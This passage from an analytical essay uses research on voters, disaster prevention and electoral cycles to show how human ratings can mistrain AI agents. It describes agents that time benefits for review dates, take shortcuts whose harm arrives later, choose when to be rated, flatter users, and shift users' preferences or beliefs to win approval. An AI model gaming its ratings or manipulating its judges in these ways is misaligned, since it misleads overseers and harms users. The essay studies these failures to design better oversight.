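Shocks that many users share are a further problem. If a recession lowers everyone's ratings at once, 10,000 ratings contain far less information than they appear to. Let ρ be the share of the variation in ratings that comes from a shared shock. With a standard deviation of 1:

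Error in the mean = √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

| Share from a shared shock | Error with 10,000 ratings | Equivalent number of independent ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 99 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 10 |

A developer who treats every rating as independent could easily credit the model for high ratings that were due to a good economy. Fowler and Hall's placebo tests exposed the same mistake in the New Jersey study.

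### Comparison with a baseline

The obvious remedy is to subtract what happened to comparable people over the same period, which would remove the market's contribution from a financial adviser's score. An adviser whose clients gained 8 percent in a year when similar investors gained 10 percent would score −2.

Subtracting a comparison group's result from a user's works only if both face nearly the same shocks. Suppose the shocks to each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of r. The difference between them then has a variance of 2(1 − r). If r is 0.9, the variance falls from 1 to 0.2. If r is 0.3, it rises to 1.4, so the adjusted score is noisier than the original. Subtracting only 30 percent of the comparison group's result would be better in that case, but the variance would still be 0.91.

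People can compare an investment's return with a market index, but they have no similar baseline for how a typical marriage or career went last year. People can also misuse a baseline, as some players in the factory games did.

Random assignment gives a developer a better comparison than any index. The developer can randomly assign similar users to one of two versions of an AI system in the same week, then compare the groups' average ratings later. A recession should affect both groups about equally, and neither group should be sicker on average. This would solve the health assistant's problem, as long as the two versions differed in how readily they sent people to a doctor and the developer compared whole groups. Comparing people who went to a doctor with people who stayed at home would bring the bias back.

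Random assignment fails when the shock favours one kind of advice. Suppose one version recommends a fund that gains 20 percent in four years out of five and loses 60 percent in the fifth, for an average return of 4 percent a year. The other version recommends a savings account that pays 5 percent every year. In four years out of five, the users with the risky fund will be happier. Asking more users won't help, because they all lived through the same market and so provide only one year's evidence about the risk. To detect the problem, the developer would need results from more years or a judge who rates the risk itself.

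Ashworth and colleagues' argument suggests that developers should be careful about discarding ratings from crisis years on the grounds that nobody could have expected users to do well. If one adviser persuaded clients to build up emergency savings and another didn't, the two might look identical until clients started losing their jobs. Subtracting the average loss from each client's result would preserve the difference between the advisers, but deleting the year would remove the best evidence about which one was better.

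## Why prevention earns little approval afterwards

Prevention often earns little approval because people see what happened and not what would have happened otherwise. In a year when nobody loses a job, clients who built up emergency savings see only the higher returns they could have earned elsewhere. If an AI agent backs up a database before changing it, the user notices a few minutes' delay. If the agent skips the backup, damages the data and then works all night to recover it, the user sees a rescue and may well be grateful.

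### Votes for relief and votes for preparedness

The best-known evidence comes from American disaster spending. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) combines county records of disaster damage, federal spending and votes in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It distinguishes relief spending after a disaster, such as compensation for farmers who lost crops, from preparedness spending beforehand, on things like flood control. It compares each county with itself over time, so lasting differences between counties can't explain the results, and it adjusts for whatever affected the whole country in a given election.

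Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending. When that spending rose from $1 to $10 a person in a county over the three years before an election, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes.

Preparedness nevertheless appeared to be excellent value. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1 percent more on it over two presidential terms cut disaster damage in the next term by 0.105 percent. Damage averaged $47 billion a term, so about $6.7 million in extra spending saved about $49 million, or about $7 per dollar. With later terms included, and allowing for interest and for wear and tear, the total saving was about $15 per dollar.

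These figures are rough, because the single-term estimate ranges from about $1.60 to $13 within its margin of error, and future projects may achieve less than past ones if governments have already done the most urgent work. But from 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for the voters' behaviour. Voters didn't reward preparedness even when a single administration started and finished the project, so confusion about whom to credit is unlikely to be the main reason. Recency bias doesn't explain it well either, because relief in the last year before an election had about the same effect as relief over three years.

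Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, but not relief for shared purposes such as clearing debris. Direct payments are easy to notice, but they are also worth more to the people who get them, so visibility may explain only part of the difference. Healy and Malhotra had no measure of news coverage, so they couldn't test whether voters had never heard of the preparedness projects.

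### How long gratitude lasts

Even very visible help earns credit for only a few years. In August 2002, about a month before a German federal election, the Elbe caused the country's worst flood in modern times. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's government sent 45,000 soldiers and created a €7.1 billion relief fund, and many people received money before they voted.

Bechtel and Hainmueller's *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?* (2011) compares how the vote for Schröder's Social Democrats changed in 29 flooded districts with how it changed elsewhere. The party's vote had risen by the same amount in both groups from 1994 to 1998, before the flood.

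| Election | Time since the flood | Extra vote in flooded districts |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 1 month | 7.1 points |
| 2005 | 3 years | 2.0 points |
| 2009 | 7 years | 0.7 to 1.3 points, not clearly different from zero |

Between 2002 and 2005 the effect halved about every 20 months, close to the year and a half that *What's the Half-Life of the Economic Vote?* estimated for economic growth. Bechtel and Hainmueller regard their results as an upper limit, because the aid was enormous, arrived just before an election and obviously came from the government. The figures may also be specific to eastern Germany, which had 27 of the 29 districts. Neugart and Rode (2018) found, using municipal data, that the governing party gained 0.9 to 2.5 points more from the flood in the east than in the west.

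A flood barrier may stand for ten years before it holds back a serious flood. If within seven years voters stop rewarding a government for providing soldiers and cash payments, they are unlikely to reward the government that built the barrier.

### When people can see the prevention

Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters seemed interested only in disaster relief. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short argue that voters want prevention but seldom hear about it. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69 percent would prioritize prevention over relief, while 20 percent would prioritize relief.

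Participants also considered a governor who had raised disaster spending by increasing taxes and cutting other programmes. Raising spending on prevention improved the governor's support 3.3 times as much as raising spending on relief did. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* found that the American public was equally interested in preparedness and relief.

Gilens and colleagues found some support for disaster prevention in real votes, where people may be less public-spirited than in surveys. From 1990 to 2022, American voters approved 82 percent of the 11 general-election referendums in which state legislatures asked them to back disaster prevention. The usual approval rate for referendums of this kind was about 75 percent. The sample is small, and legislatures sometimes held these votes just after a disaster. In a referendum, voters are asked about prevention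 directly, whereas in a presidential election they would have to remember it themselves.

People may also doubt that prevention works. *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?* (Hartmann, 2023) tested this in southern Malawi, where floods come almost every year. Participants imagined that a flood had occurred and chose between two candidates for parliament. The study randomly varied whether each candidate had worked on preparedness or relief, and how well that work had turned out. Relief efforts won more support than preparedness efforts, but effective preparedness won about as much support as effective relief. Over six rounds, participants who repeatedly saw preparedness succeed began to give more credit for the effort itself.

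Seeing only the damage may not have the same effect. *Disaster Relief Over Climate Action*, on The Journal of Politics Blog, reports that in a survey of more than 600,000 people after the 2021 German floods, direct exposure had a negligible effect on concern about the climate. But climate policy protects any one town from flooding only very indirectly, so flood victims might have felt differently about a local barrier.

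Doubts about prevention can be reasonable. Hartmann describes a 2019 model by Sean Gailmard and John Patty in which corrupt politicians can profit from unnecessary prevention projects. Voters know less than politicians about the danger, so they treat spending on prevention as a sign of corruption. Users might likewise suspect that an AI system's warnings are meant mainly to protect its developer.

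Some prevention does win votes. Mexico City ran a programme to help households withstand water shortages. In *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy*, Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez (2025) found that neighbourhoods in the programme supported the party behind it more than similar neighbourhoods did. They suggest that households came to rely less on inadequate water sources, which people would notice in daily life. Most precautions have no such everyday benefit; a backup, for example, is useful only when something goes wrong.

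### Judging a decision by its result

Outcome bias means judging the quality of a decision by how it turned out, even when the judge knows everything the decision-maker knew. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988 in a series of experiments on students. In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8 percent of patients. Students rated the decision higher if the patient survived, although the odds were the same either way. Students who were asked thought that outcomes shouldn't affect such ratings, but outcomes affected their ratings anyway.

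In some of the experiments, students judged decisions about gambles and learned what the rejected option would have paid. They rated the decision-maker's thinking more highly when the rejected option turned out badly. A judge who could see the averted loss might therefore give a precaution more credit, but in most real cases nobody can see it.

Hindsight bias is the mistaken belief, after an event, that one knew all along what would happen. Herz, Kistler and colleagues measured it during the Covid-19 pandemic in *Hindsight Bias and Trust in Government* (2022). On 15 March 2020 they asked Americans which restrictions the government should impose. In mid-April, 805 of the participants returned, and the researchers paid them 25 cents for each earlier answer they recalled correctly. Participants also said what they now thought the government should have done in March.

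The average answer in March was 0.61, on a scale from 0 for the loosest policies to 1 for the strictest. In April people thought 0.76 would have been right, and they remembered having said 0.70, which is more than halfway from their actual answer to their new opinion.

To test whether this affected trust in the government, Herz and colleagues randomly varied the order of the questions. Half the participants gave their new opinion before trying to recall the old one, which increased their hindsight bias by 36 percent. Their trust in the government fell 86 percent more than the other group's. People who think they saw the danger in March will naturally blame a government that didn't act on it.

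The evidence on trust is weaker than the evidence on memory. The difference in trust between the groups was only just statistically significant (p = .047), and a second test gave p = .099. Attributing the difference to hindsight bias also means assuming that the question order affected trust only by changing people's memories, which the researchers can't prove.

Hindsight bias can distort how users judge an AI system's precautions in either direction. After a loss, a user may think the danger was obvious and blame the system too harshly for skipping a precaution. When the system takes a precaution and nothing goes wrong, the user may think it was obvious that nothing would, and resent the delay it caused. If losses are rare, the second reaction will be far more common.

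### A good precaution that ratings would remove

Even an unbiased judge can undervalue prevention if the sample is small. Suppose each database backup costs 1 and prevents a loss of 1,000 that would otherwise occur in one case out of 500. The backup saves an average of 2 per case, for an expected net gain of 1.

A developer now tries the agent without backups on 100 cases. The chance that no loss occurs is:

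(499/500)^100 ≈ 0.82

In about 82 percent of such batches, backups would therefore look like pure waste, and training on the ratings would teach the agent to drop them. The table shows how the risk of this mistake falls as the sample grows, assuming ratings reflect costs and losses exactly.

| Cases without a backup | Chance that backups look not worth their cost |
|---|---|
| 100 | 82% |
| 500 | 37% |
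| 2,500 | 12% |
| 10,000 | 1% |

Ratings rarely reflect losses exactly. Suppose users give five stars when nothing goes wrong, 4.9 stars when they have to wait for a backup, and one star after a loss. Without backups the average is 4.992, so dropping them looks better however many ratings the developer collects. The loss was 1,000 times as bad as the delay, but it lowers the rating only 40 times as much because the scale stops at one star.

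Comparisons lose the same information. If raters see how each case would end with and without a backup, and always pick the better result, they will prefer no backup in 499 cases out of 500. A Bradley–Terry reward model would then score skipping the backup about 6.2 points higher than making one. As in Christiano's bridge example, the severity of the rare loss doesn't affect the result.

### How to give prevention its due

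Large samples can solve the problem if losses are fairly common and independent of each other, and if ratings reflect the size of each loss. A disaster that hits every user at once provides only one observation, however many people rate it. The sample must also include cases without the precaution. If an agent always makes a backup, its record shows delays and no losses, and even a million such cases would not show what the backups were worth. A developer could randomly skip some backups of test data, but randomly skipping medical checks would expose people to harm.

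When a precaution is too dangerous to leave out in real life, a developer can simulate the same case with and without it and show raters both outcomes. In a real case, they would see only one. The developer can also make disasters more frequent in the simulation. If they occur in one case out of five instead of one in 500, a batch of 100 will almost certainly contain some.

The developer then has to correct for the extra disasters by weighting each disaster at a hundredth of normal and each uneventful case at about 1.25 times normal. This gives the correct estimated saving of 2 per case. Without the correction, backups would seem to save 200 per case, and the agent could learn to take precautions that cost 100 times what they are worth.

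The correction depends on how accurately the developer estimates the real risk. If losses occur once in 2,000 cases, a backup saves 0.5 on average but costs 1, so it isn't worth making. In a simulation where losses are sufficiently more common than that, the backup would still appear worthwhile.

Another approach is to judge the decision on what the agent could have known at the time. Raters would see the odds and costs but not the result, as they would when approving a plan in advance. They could then work out that paying 1 to avoid an average loss of 2 is sensible, even in the 499 cases where nothing would have gone wrong. Hiding the result also prevents outcome bias. If raters have to know the result, the pandemic study suggests first asking what they thought beforehand, and then what the agent should have done. A written record from the time would be safer than memory.

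This works best for familiar risks with good records, such as equipment failures. When nobody knows the odds, raters who don't see results may approve useless precautions for years or fail to ask for necessary ones. The developer can pool results from thousands of users to improve the estimate of the risk, then have raters judge each decision by the estimate available when the agent made it. If an agent skipped a backup before anyone knew about a software fault, raters wouldn't blame it for the first loss, but they would blame it for skipping a backup again after the fault became known.

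## Good results timed for the verdict

Precautions often earn little approval because nobody sees what they prevented. Other good work earns little because its benefits arrive after the verdict, and some harmful work earns approval because the harm appears only later. An agent that knows when the verdict will come can therefore improve its rating by speeding up good results and delaying bad ones. Governments that do this before elections create an electoral cycle. Economists call it a political business cycle when it affects growth, unemployment and inflation, and a political budget cycle when it affects taxes and spending.

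### A boom now and inflation later

William Nordhaus published the first formal model of the cycle in 1975 and reviewed it alongside competing models in *Alternative Approaches to the Political Business Cycle* (1989). In his model, politicians care only about winning, and voters look back at how the economy has done without trying to predict what comes next. A government can reduce unemployment by stimulating the economy, for instance with lower interest rates, but this also raises inflation, partly at once and partly later.

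Suppose a stimulus in an election year cuts unemployment by 1 percentage point, adds 0.5 points to inflation before the vote and adds another 1.5 points afterwards. Voters who dislike a point of inflation as much as a point of unemployment are 0.5 points better off on election day, so the stimulus wins the government votes, but they end up 1 point worse off overall.

Once re-elected, the government fights the inflation by slowing the economy. This carries little electoral risk, because voters with recency bias will give those early years little weight at the next election. The model therefore predicts restraint after each election and stimulus before the next one. It also predicts high inflation over the long run, because the political system has a short time horizon.

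Stimulating the economy before every election keeps winning votes only if voters keep falling for it. Nordhaus notes that if voters knew as much as politicians and thought ahead, they would see through the stimulus, and politicians would have no reason to try it. Employers and workers can also learn to expect inflation before every election. If they set wages accordingly, the stimulus raises prices without creating jobs.

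### Why voters who know the trick still pay for it

A cycle can survive even if voters understand it perfectly, as Rogoff and Sibert showed in *Elections and Macroeconomic Policy Cycles* (1988). Their voters want a competent government, meaning one that needs less revenue to provide the same services:

Services = competence + taxes + money printed

Taxes are a better way to fund government spending than printing money, which distorts the economy. But voters see their tax bills before the election, and the government prints the rest of the money it needs afterwards. Competence partly carries over from one period to the next, so voters have good reason to prefer a government that is doing well now.

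In a simplified example, services cost 100. A competent government saves 20 and needs 80 in taxes, while a weak one saves 10 and needs 90. Both value looking competent at 225 and count the harm from printing money as the square of the amount printed. If a competent government charged 80, a weak one would charge 80 too and print the missing 10, because the harm of 100 is less than the 225 it would gain. To distinguish itself, a competent government therefore has to cut taxes to 75. A weak one would then have to print 15 to match it, and the 225 of harm would cancel the gain from looking competent.

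The competent government prints 5, and the weak one charges 90 and prints nothing. Voters can tell which government is competent, but they get some unnecessary inflation. In the full model, which has many levels of competence, governments in the middle of the range print the most. No government prints in years without an election, because voters will learn how competent it is before they next vote. Rogoff and Sibert add that elections may be worthwhile despite this inflation, because they give the public more competent governments on average.

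In a 1990 follow-up, Kenneth Rogoff modeled a government that chooses between spending that voters see before the election and investment that they see only afterwards. This gives the government a reason to raise benefits in an election year and postpone a new water main.

Nordhaus's model implies a cycle in unemployment and inflation, whereas the later models imply one in taxes, spending and the money supply, whether or not the economy booms.

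### Nixon and the Federal Reserve

Richard Nixon is the best-known example of a politician who tried to time a boom. He wanted the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to make borrowing cheaper in 1971, ahead of the 1972 presidential election. The bank's chairman, Arthur Burns, a Republican and a friend of Nixon's, reportedly gave in.

In *Political Pressure on the Fed*, Drechsel (2026) measured the effects of such pressure using presidents' daily schedules, which recorded more than 800 meetings and calls with Federal Reserve officials between 1933 and 2016. Nixon had 160 of them and Bill Clinton had 6. Nixon and Burns spoke 17 times in each of the last two quarters of 1971.

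Presidents may also talk to the central bank to get advice in a recession, so the number of contacts alone doesn't measure pressure. Drechsel uses a statistical model to identify occasions when contacts rose, interest rates fell and prices went up, after allowing for earlier economic conditions. Drechsel also assumes that political pressure was the main reason for the surge in contacts in late 1971.

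On this basis, pressure that produces ten extra contacts in a quarter cuts interest rates by about 1 percentage point at first and leaves prices 4 percent higher after several years. Six months of pressure at half Nixon's level raises prices by about 7 percent over the following decade, or 0.7 percent a year. Maryland Today's *UMD Study Presidential Pressure on Fed Boosts Inflation Down the Road*, which covered an earlier version of the research, reported a 16 percent rise in prices from all of Nixon's pressure in 1971.

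Drechsel found little sign that the pressure increased output, and none that it reduced unemployment. Pressure from a president tends to reach the newspapers, and it raised people's expectations of inflation much more than an ordinary interest rate cut did. Nixon may have caused the inflation in Nordhaus's model without the boom. Politicians can time policy for an election and still not get the results they want.

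The model assumes that prices rise at first, so its real findings are the size and duration of the rise. Other events in 1971, including the collapse of the Bretton Woods system of exchange rates, could also have affected prices. To check this, Drechsel estimated the effect of a general inflationary shock in 1971 without using the data on contacts, and found only a short-lived rise in prices. Adding Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the bank in the 1960s gave results similar to the main ones. Even so, the estimates depend heavily on the behaviour of two presidents.

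### Spending before elections

Governments control their own spending more directly than they control growth, and the evidence for a spending cycle is stronger. Some of the clearest evidence comes from Russia. *Opportunistic Political Cycles* (Akhmedov and Zhuravskaya, 2003) tracks monthly regional budgets through 159 elections for governor between 1996 and 2003.

| Item | Before the election | Afterwards |
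|---|---|---|
| Total spending | Up 13% over a year | Down 17% in the election month and the next |
| Social spending | Up 34% over six months | Down 23% in the next month |
| Spending on the media | Up 30% over six months | Down 35% within two months |
| Subsidies to industry | Up 28% over two months | Down 32% within two months |
| Unpaid wages of public workers | Down 52% over a year | Began to build up again |

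Industrial growth showed no such cycle, which fits Rogoff's theory better than Nordhaus's. The changes were also so brief that quarterly averages would have hidden much of the effect, because a jump in spending one month before an election and a drop one month after it partly cancel out. The researchers think this is one reason earlier studies found weaker cycles.

The unpaid wages show how timing alone can harm people. Regional governments let wage debts to public workers build up, then paid off much of what they owed shortly before the vote. A teacher who was eventually paid everything still went months without full pay, often with no savings and no way to borrow.

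Voters rewarded governors for these spending cycles. If a governor's cycle was 10 percent larger, the ratio of the governor's votes to the main challenger's was about 3.5 percent higher. The true effect may be larger, because governors who were sure of winning had less need to spend. Cycles were smaller in regions with freer media, more transparent government and better-educated voters. Where the media were freer, a cycle of the same size also won fewer votes.

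The cycles shrank by more than 30 percent with each round of elections. Voters may have learned to discount the spending, but most of the decline came when Vladimir Putin replaced Boris Yeltsin as president, and Putin may have watched the regions more closely. The data can't separate the two explanations. *Political Business Cycles in Russia* (Turovsky and Sukhova, 2024) found that regional spending depends on the timing of federal elections. That would make sense if governors now care more about the Kremlin's verdict than about local voters'.

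By contrast, *How Do Budget Deficits and Economic Growth Affect Reelection Prospects?* (Brender and Drazen, 2006) found no group of countries in which national budget deficits helped leaders win. It covered 347 elections in 74 democracies from 1960 to 2003. In developed countries, improving the budget balance by 1 percent of GDP in election year raised the chance of re-election by 7 to 9 percentage points. In less developed countries, election-year deficits made no clear difference. Voters there rewarded growth over the whole term, with no extra reward for growth in the final year.

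These results are puzzling because the same researchers had found in 2005 that new democracies run larger deficits before elections. This pattern appeared only in roughly the first four elections after a country became democratic, and it disappeared from a larger international sample when they removed those elections. Leaders in new democracies therefore seem to overspend before elections without gaining votes.

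Perhaps those leaders misjudge their voters. Or votes may depend on what the money is spent on, such as overdue wages, rather than on the size of the deficit. The Russian governors financed part of their spending from federal transfers and extra revenue, and that part wouldn't show up as a deficit. Leaders who expect to lose may also spend more, which would make deficits look less effective at winning votes than they are.

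Meta-analyses, which pool estimates from many studies, have found smaller average cycles than early studies reported. That would happen if studies that found a cycle were easier to publish. Electoral cycles are real but far from universal. They seem to be largest when voters are inexperienced or poorly informed, and many users of AI systems are both.

### An AI agent with a known review date

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its software and rates the agent's work every December. The agent can put a unit of effort into a quick fix, which yields a benefit of 1 before the rating, or into reorganising the code, which yields a benefit of 2 after it. Reorganising the code is better for the company, but the rating counts only benefits that have arrived by December, so an agent that maximises its rating always chooses the quick fix.

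Now suppose the company varies the date, so that the verdict falls after the late benefit with probability p:

Expected credit for the quick fix = 1

Expected credit for investing = 2p

The agent invests only if p is above 0.5. More generally, if the late benefit is R times as large as the early one, p has to be above 1/R. A late benefit 5 times as large needs more than a 20 percent chance of arriving in time, while one 1.2 times as large needs more than about 83 percent. So as p falls, the first investments the agent gives up are those with modest gains.

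Delayed losses follow the same rule. If a shortcut gains 1 immediately and loses 3 later, its expected credit is 1 − 3p, so the agent takes the shortcut unless p is above one third.

As with pandering, training can produce this behaviour without foresight or intention to deceive. Suppose the agent starts out equally likely to choose the quick fix or the reorganisation, and each round of training multiplies the weight on each choice by e^(0.1 × rating). If the quick fix gets a rating of 1 and the reorganisation gets 0, the agent chooses the quick fix 99.3 percent of the time after 50 rounds.

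Good early results would also reveal little about such an agent. In Rogoff and Sibert's model, low taxes are a sign of competence only because every government cares at least slightly about the harm from printing money. A government that cared only about winning would print any amount for the smallest gain in votes, so voters could learn nothing about its competence from their tax bills. An agent trained only to get good ratings is close to that case.

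There is little direct evidence on whether AI agents time their work this way. The closest comes from the shopping research, where moving the rating to after the result largely removed the reward for false assurances. But the chatbot couldn't choose between early and late work, and it had no dates to plan around. A direct test would give agents the same long project with different review dates and compare how much effort they put in at each stage. It would need frequent measurements close to the review, because averages over longer periods could hide a cycle as short as Russia's.

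### Hiding the date

The obvious remedy is to hide from the agent when the verdict will come. Whether this helps depends on how long good work takes to show results.

Suppose the agent has one unit of effort each month, and the company still rates it at the end of December. If an investment takes four months to pay off, an agent that knows the date invests from January to August and switches to quick fixes in September. Training could produce this pattern if the agent's inputs included the date or a message about the coming review. An agent without such clues can't tell August from October. Training then favours investing all year, because investing earns credit in eight months out of twelve, for an average of 1.33 a month, compared with 1 for quick fixes.

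If investments take eight months to pay off, they earn credit in only four of the twelve months, an average of 0.67. An agent that can't tell the date then never invests.

| Time until an investment pays off | Total benefit if the agent knows the date | Total benefit if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 20 | 24 |
| 8 months | 16 | 12 |

These totals include benefits that arrive after December. Hiding the date removes the cycle in both cases, but in the second case it does so by removing the investment. A developer who hid the date and saw steady behaviour all year might wrongly conclude that the problem was gone.

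Choosing a random month within each year has another weakness. If no verdict has come by November, the agent can work out that one is close. The company could avoid this by giving every month the same chance of a verdict, regardless of how long ago the last one was. If that chance were 10 percent, the probability of no verdict would be 53 percent over six months and 48 percent over seven, so investments that yield 2 within six months would be worthwhile. A 5 percent chance would extend this limit to 13 months, but the average wait for a verdict would rise from 10 months to 20, so the company would have fewer ratings to learn from.

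The date of the verdict may also be hard to hide. A request for a progress report or a sudden interest in old files could reveal it, and training would reward an agent for responding to any such clue.

Letting the agent choose the date would be worse still. Some governments can call an election early, and economists have noted that holding elections during booms can create a cycle without any change in policy. A chatbot that decides when to ask for a rating has the same power. Suppose its monthly results are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A rating in the best of 12 months would average about 1.6, even though the chatbot had done nothing to improve its work.

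### More verdicts, later penalties and better-informed judges

Frequent verdicts can make the problem better or worse, depending on which actions each verdict affects. If the company rates the software agent every three months, and each rating affects only the work done in those three months, an investment that takes four months earns no credit. The agent therefore makes only quick fixes, and the total benefit falls to 12, compared with 20 under a yearly review.

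If later ratings also count toward earlier work, investing is always the better choice and the total rises to 24. But the company then has to work out which earlier action produced each result. It also loses the MONA method's protection against long schemes, because training that rewards an improvement nine months later can also reward a scheme that takes that long to succeed.

The company could instead keep the December rating and lower it for any harm it finds later. Voters can't do much of this. Nixon left office in 1974, and much of the price rise that Drechsel estimates would have come too late for voters to punish him for it. A developer can keep training a model for as long as it is in use, if good records link each late harm to the action that caused it.

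Such penalties have to allow for harm that nobody finds. Suppose the company traces only one in five delayed harms to their source. If it deducts the actual harm of 3 each time, a shortcut that gains 1 has an expected penalty of 0.6 and is still worth taking. The penalty has to be above 5 to prevent this. But then halving the chance that a fault is found improves an agent's expected rating as much as halving the chance that it happens. Large penalties also discourage useful work if some faults come from bad luck. The company would do better to spend more on finding faults, because it could then keep the penalties closer to the actual harm.

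A judge who can recognise unfinished work reduces the need for both delay and penalties. In Rogoff and Sibert's model, the cycle disappears if voters know on election day how competent the government is. The Russian evidence also suggests this, although regions with freer media differ from others in many respects. An experienced engineer could likewise inspect the software agent's reorganised code in December and give credit for its likely benefits.

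The engineer doesn't have to be right every time. Suppose that when the verdict comes too early, the engineer recognises the full value of an investment with probability s, and otherwise gives it nothing:

Expected credit for investing = 2 × (p + (1 − p) × s)

If p is 0.3 and s is 0.4, the expected credit is 1.16, so the agent invests. The varied dates alone would have given 0.6 and the inspection alone 0.8, and neither would have been enough. A company that can't wait for every result could therefore combine a moderate delay with a moderately good inspection.

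But the credit the engineer gives for unfinished work is a forecast, so an agent can inflate it, just as the chatbot inflated the shopper's rating at the checkout. The company can limit this by checking a random sample of projects once their benefits should have appeared and comparing the results with the engineer's estimates. If the projects the engineer rated highest regularly turn out worst, the engineer is rewarding presentation.

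## How an agent can shape the person who will judge it

An agent that can't choose when the verdict comes may still be able to change the person who gives it. Write a person's approval as:

Approval = A(x, θ)

In this section, x stands for the results of the agent's action, and θ for the judge's state of mind when they give the verdict. That includes beliefs and mood as well as preferences, which were all θ covered in earlier sections. An AI running coach can raise A by making a user faster, which improves x, or by convincing the user that speed doesn't matter, which changes θ.

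Changing θ can be honest. For example, a coach may be right to tell someone with a bad knee to forget about speed. Like pandering, changing θ doesn't require a plan, and the agent may do it without ever representing the user's state of mind as something to control.

### What delay does to each route

Delay gives the judge better knowledge of x, but it also gives the agent more time to act on θ. Suppose an honest financial adviser has a plan worth 2 and says so. A flattering adviser has a plan worth 1, claims that it is worth 3, and earns an extra 0.03 of goodwill every month through friendly conversation. The client knows a share k of the results and relies on the adviser's forecast for the rest:

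Rating = k × results + (1 − k) × forecast + goodwill

| Time of the rating | Share of results known | Honest adviser | Flattering adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0% | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| After 1 year | 80% | 2.00 | 1.76 |
| After 3 years | 100% | 2.00 | 2.08 |

Waiting a year corrects the false forecast, but after three years the flattering adviser wins again, even though the client now knows exactly what both plans achieved.

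The outcome depends on how long goodwill lasts. If a fifth of the goodwill wore off every month, it would never rise above 0.15, and the honest adviser would win easily after three years.

### Why a simulated result doesn't protect the judge's values

In Liang and colleagues' method, the chatbot's false claims can't improve the simulated result. But the conversation may have changed the customer who judges that result.

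Suppose a shopper who wanted 8K resolution buys a television with only 4K. The purchase scores −1 by the shopper's original preferences, but it might score 0.8 if the chatbot has convinced the shopper that nobody can see the difference. The world model is accurate about the resolution in both cases. The shopping experiments could still detect such a loss, because the researchers scored purchases against requirements fixed in advance. Detecting it would be harder with a year of career advice, because few people write down what they want from it.

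False beliefs can also survive if the result doesn't test them. A shopper who believes that all televisions flicker won't blame the chatbot for recommending one that does.

The chatbot might be right about 4K, since few people could tell the difference on a small screen across a large room. If so, it has saved the shopper money and deserves the higher rating. But the rating alone doesn't show whether the chatbot gave good advice about what to want or a convenient excuse.

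### Rewards that depend on changeable preferences

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user, Alice, who asks an AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her later satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up eating badly and be sincerely satisfied, though that outcome might have horrified her at the start.

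Carroll and colleagues replace the usual fixed reward function with a family of functions, R_θ, one for each state of mind θ the person could be in. The same person can therefore score the same action differently in different states of mind. The AI's actions can change both the outside world and θ.

In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob rates being shown them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates being shown more at +100. If the AI stops, he returns to his natural state. No policy is best according to both versions of Bob, so the developer has to decide which version's ratings count.

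If Bob scores each step as it happens, three steps of conspiracy theories give −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so converting him is the best policy over any horizon longer than two steps. If Bob scores everything at the end, the converted Bob also scores the first step, so converting him is worthwhile even over a single step.

Hindsight approval is close to what Carroll and colleagues call final reward, which scores the AI at the end of the period. Scoring at the end is appealing because people usually judge better with experience. But Carroll and colleagues describe final reward as "carte blanche" for influence because it ignores what the person thought before the AI changed their mind.

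Keeping to Bob's original opinion isn't safe either. If he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the AI would have a reason to keep him one. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he scored every further step at −10.

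Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a weakness in each.

| Whose scores count | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Changing the person can pay off later |
| The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | Early views become locked in |
| The person as they would have been without the AI | The AI gets no credit for helping people improve on that |
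| The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person at each moment, with no planning ahead | Quick influence still pays, and the AI is less capable |
| One version of the person, chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every version, none of whom may end up worse off than without the AI | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

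Changing the horizon doesn't solve the problem. A longer one makes slow kinds of influence possible and gives the agent time to benefit from them. If influencing someone first reduces reward by 10 and then adds 0.5 to every later step, the agent makes up the loss after 20 steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple class of cases with two states of mind and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the person scores each moment as it comes, and the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, influence always produces more total reward over a long enough horizon.

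A longer horizon can also reveal the drawbacks of influence. Clickbait gets clicks right away but makes people trust the recommendations less, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A developer therefore can't call a horizon safe without knowing which kinds of influence are available to the agent and how long their effects last.

### Giving the agent no credit for influence

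Another approach is to leave the agent able to influence the judge but remove the reward for doing so. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) applies this idea to a "delicate state", something the agent should have no reason to control. The judge's state of mind is a natural candidate.

The method depends on instrumental control incentives, which *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains with a thought experiment in which the agent can choose its effect on θ separately from all its other effects. If that choice would change the agent's score, the agent has an incentive to control θ.

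A path-specific objective removes this incentive by scoring an action through the permitted route only:

Ordinary score = A(x(a), θ(a))

Path-specific score = A(x(a), θ(ā))

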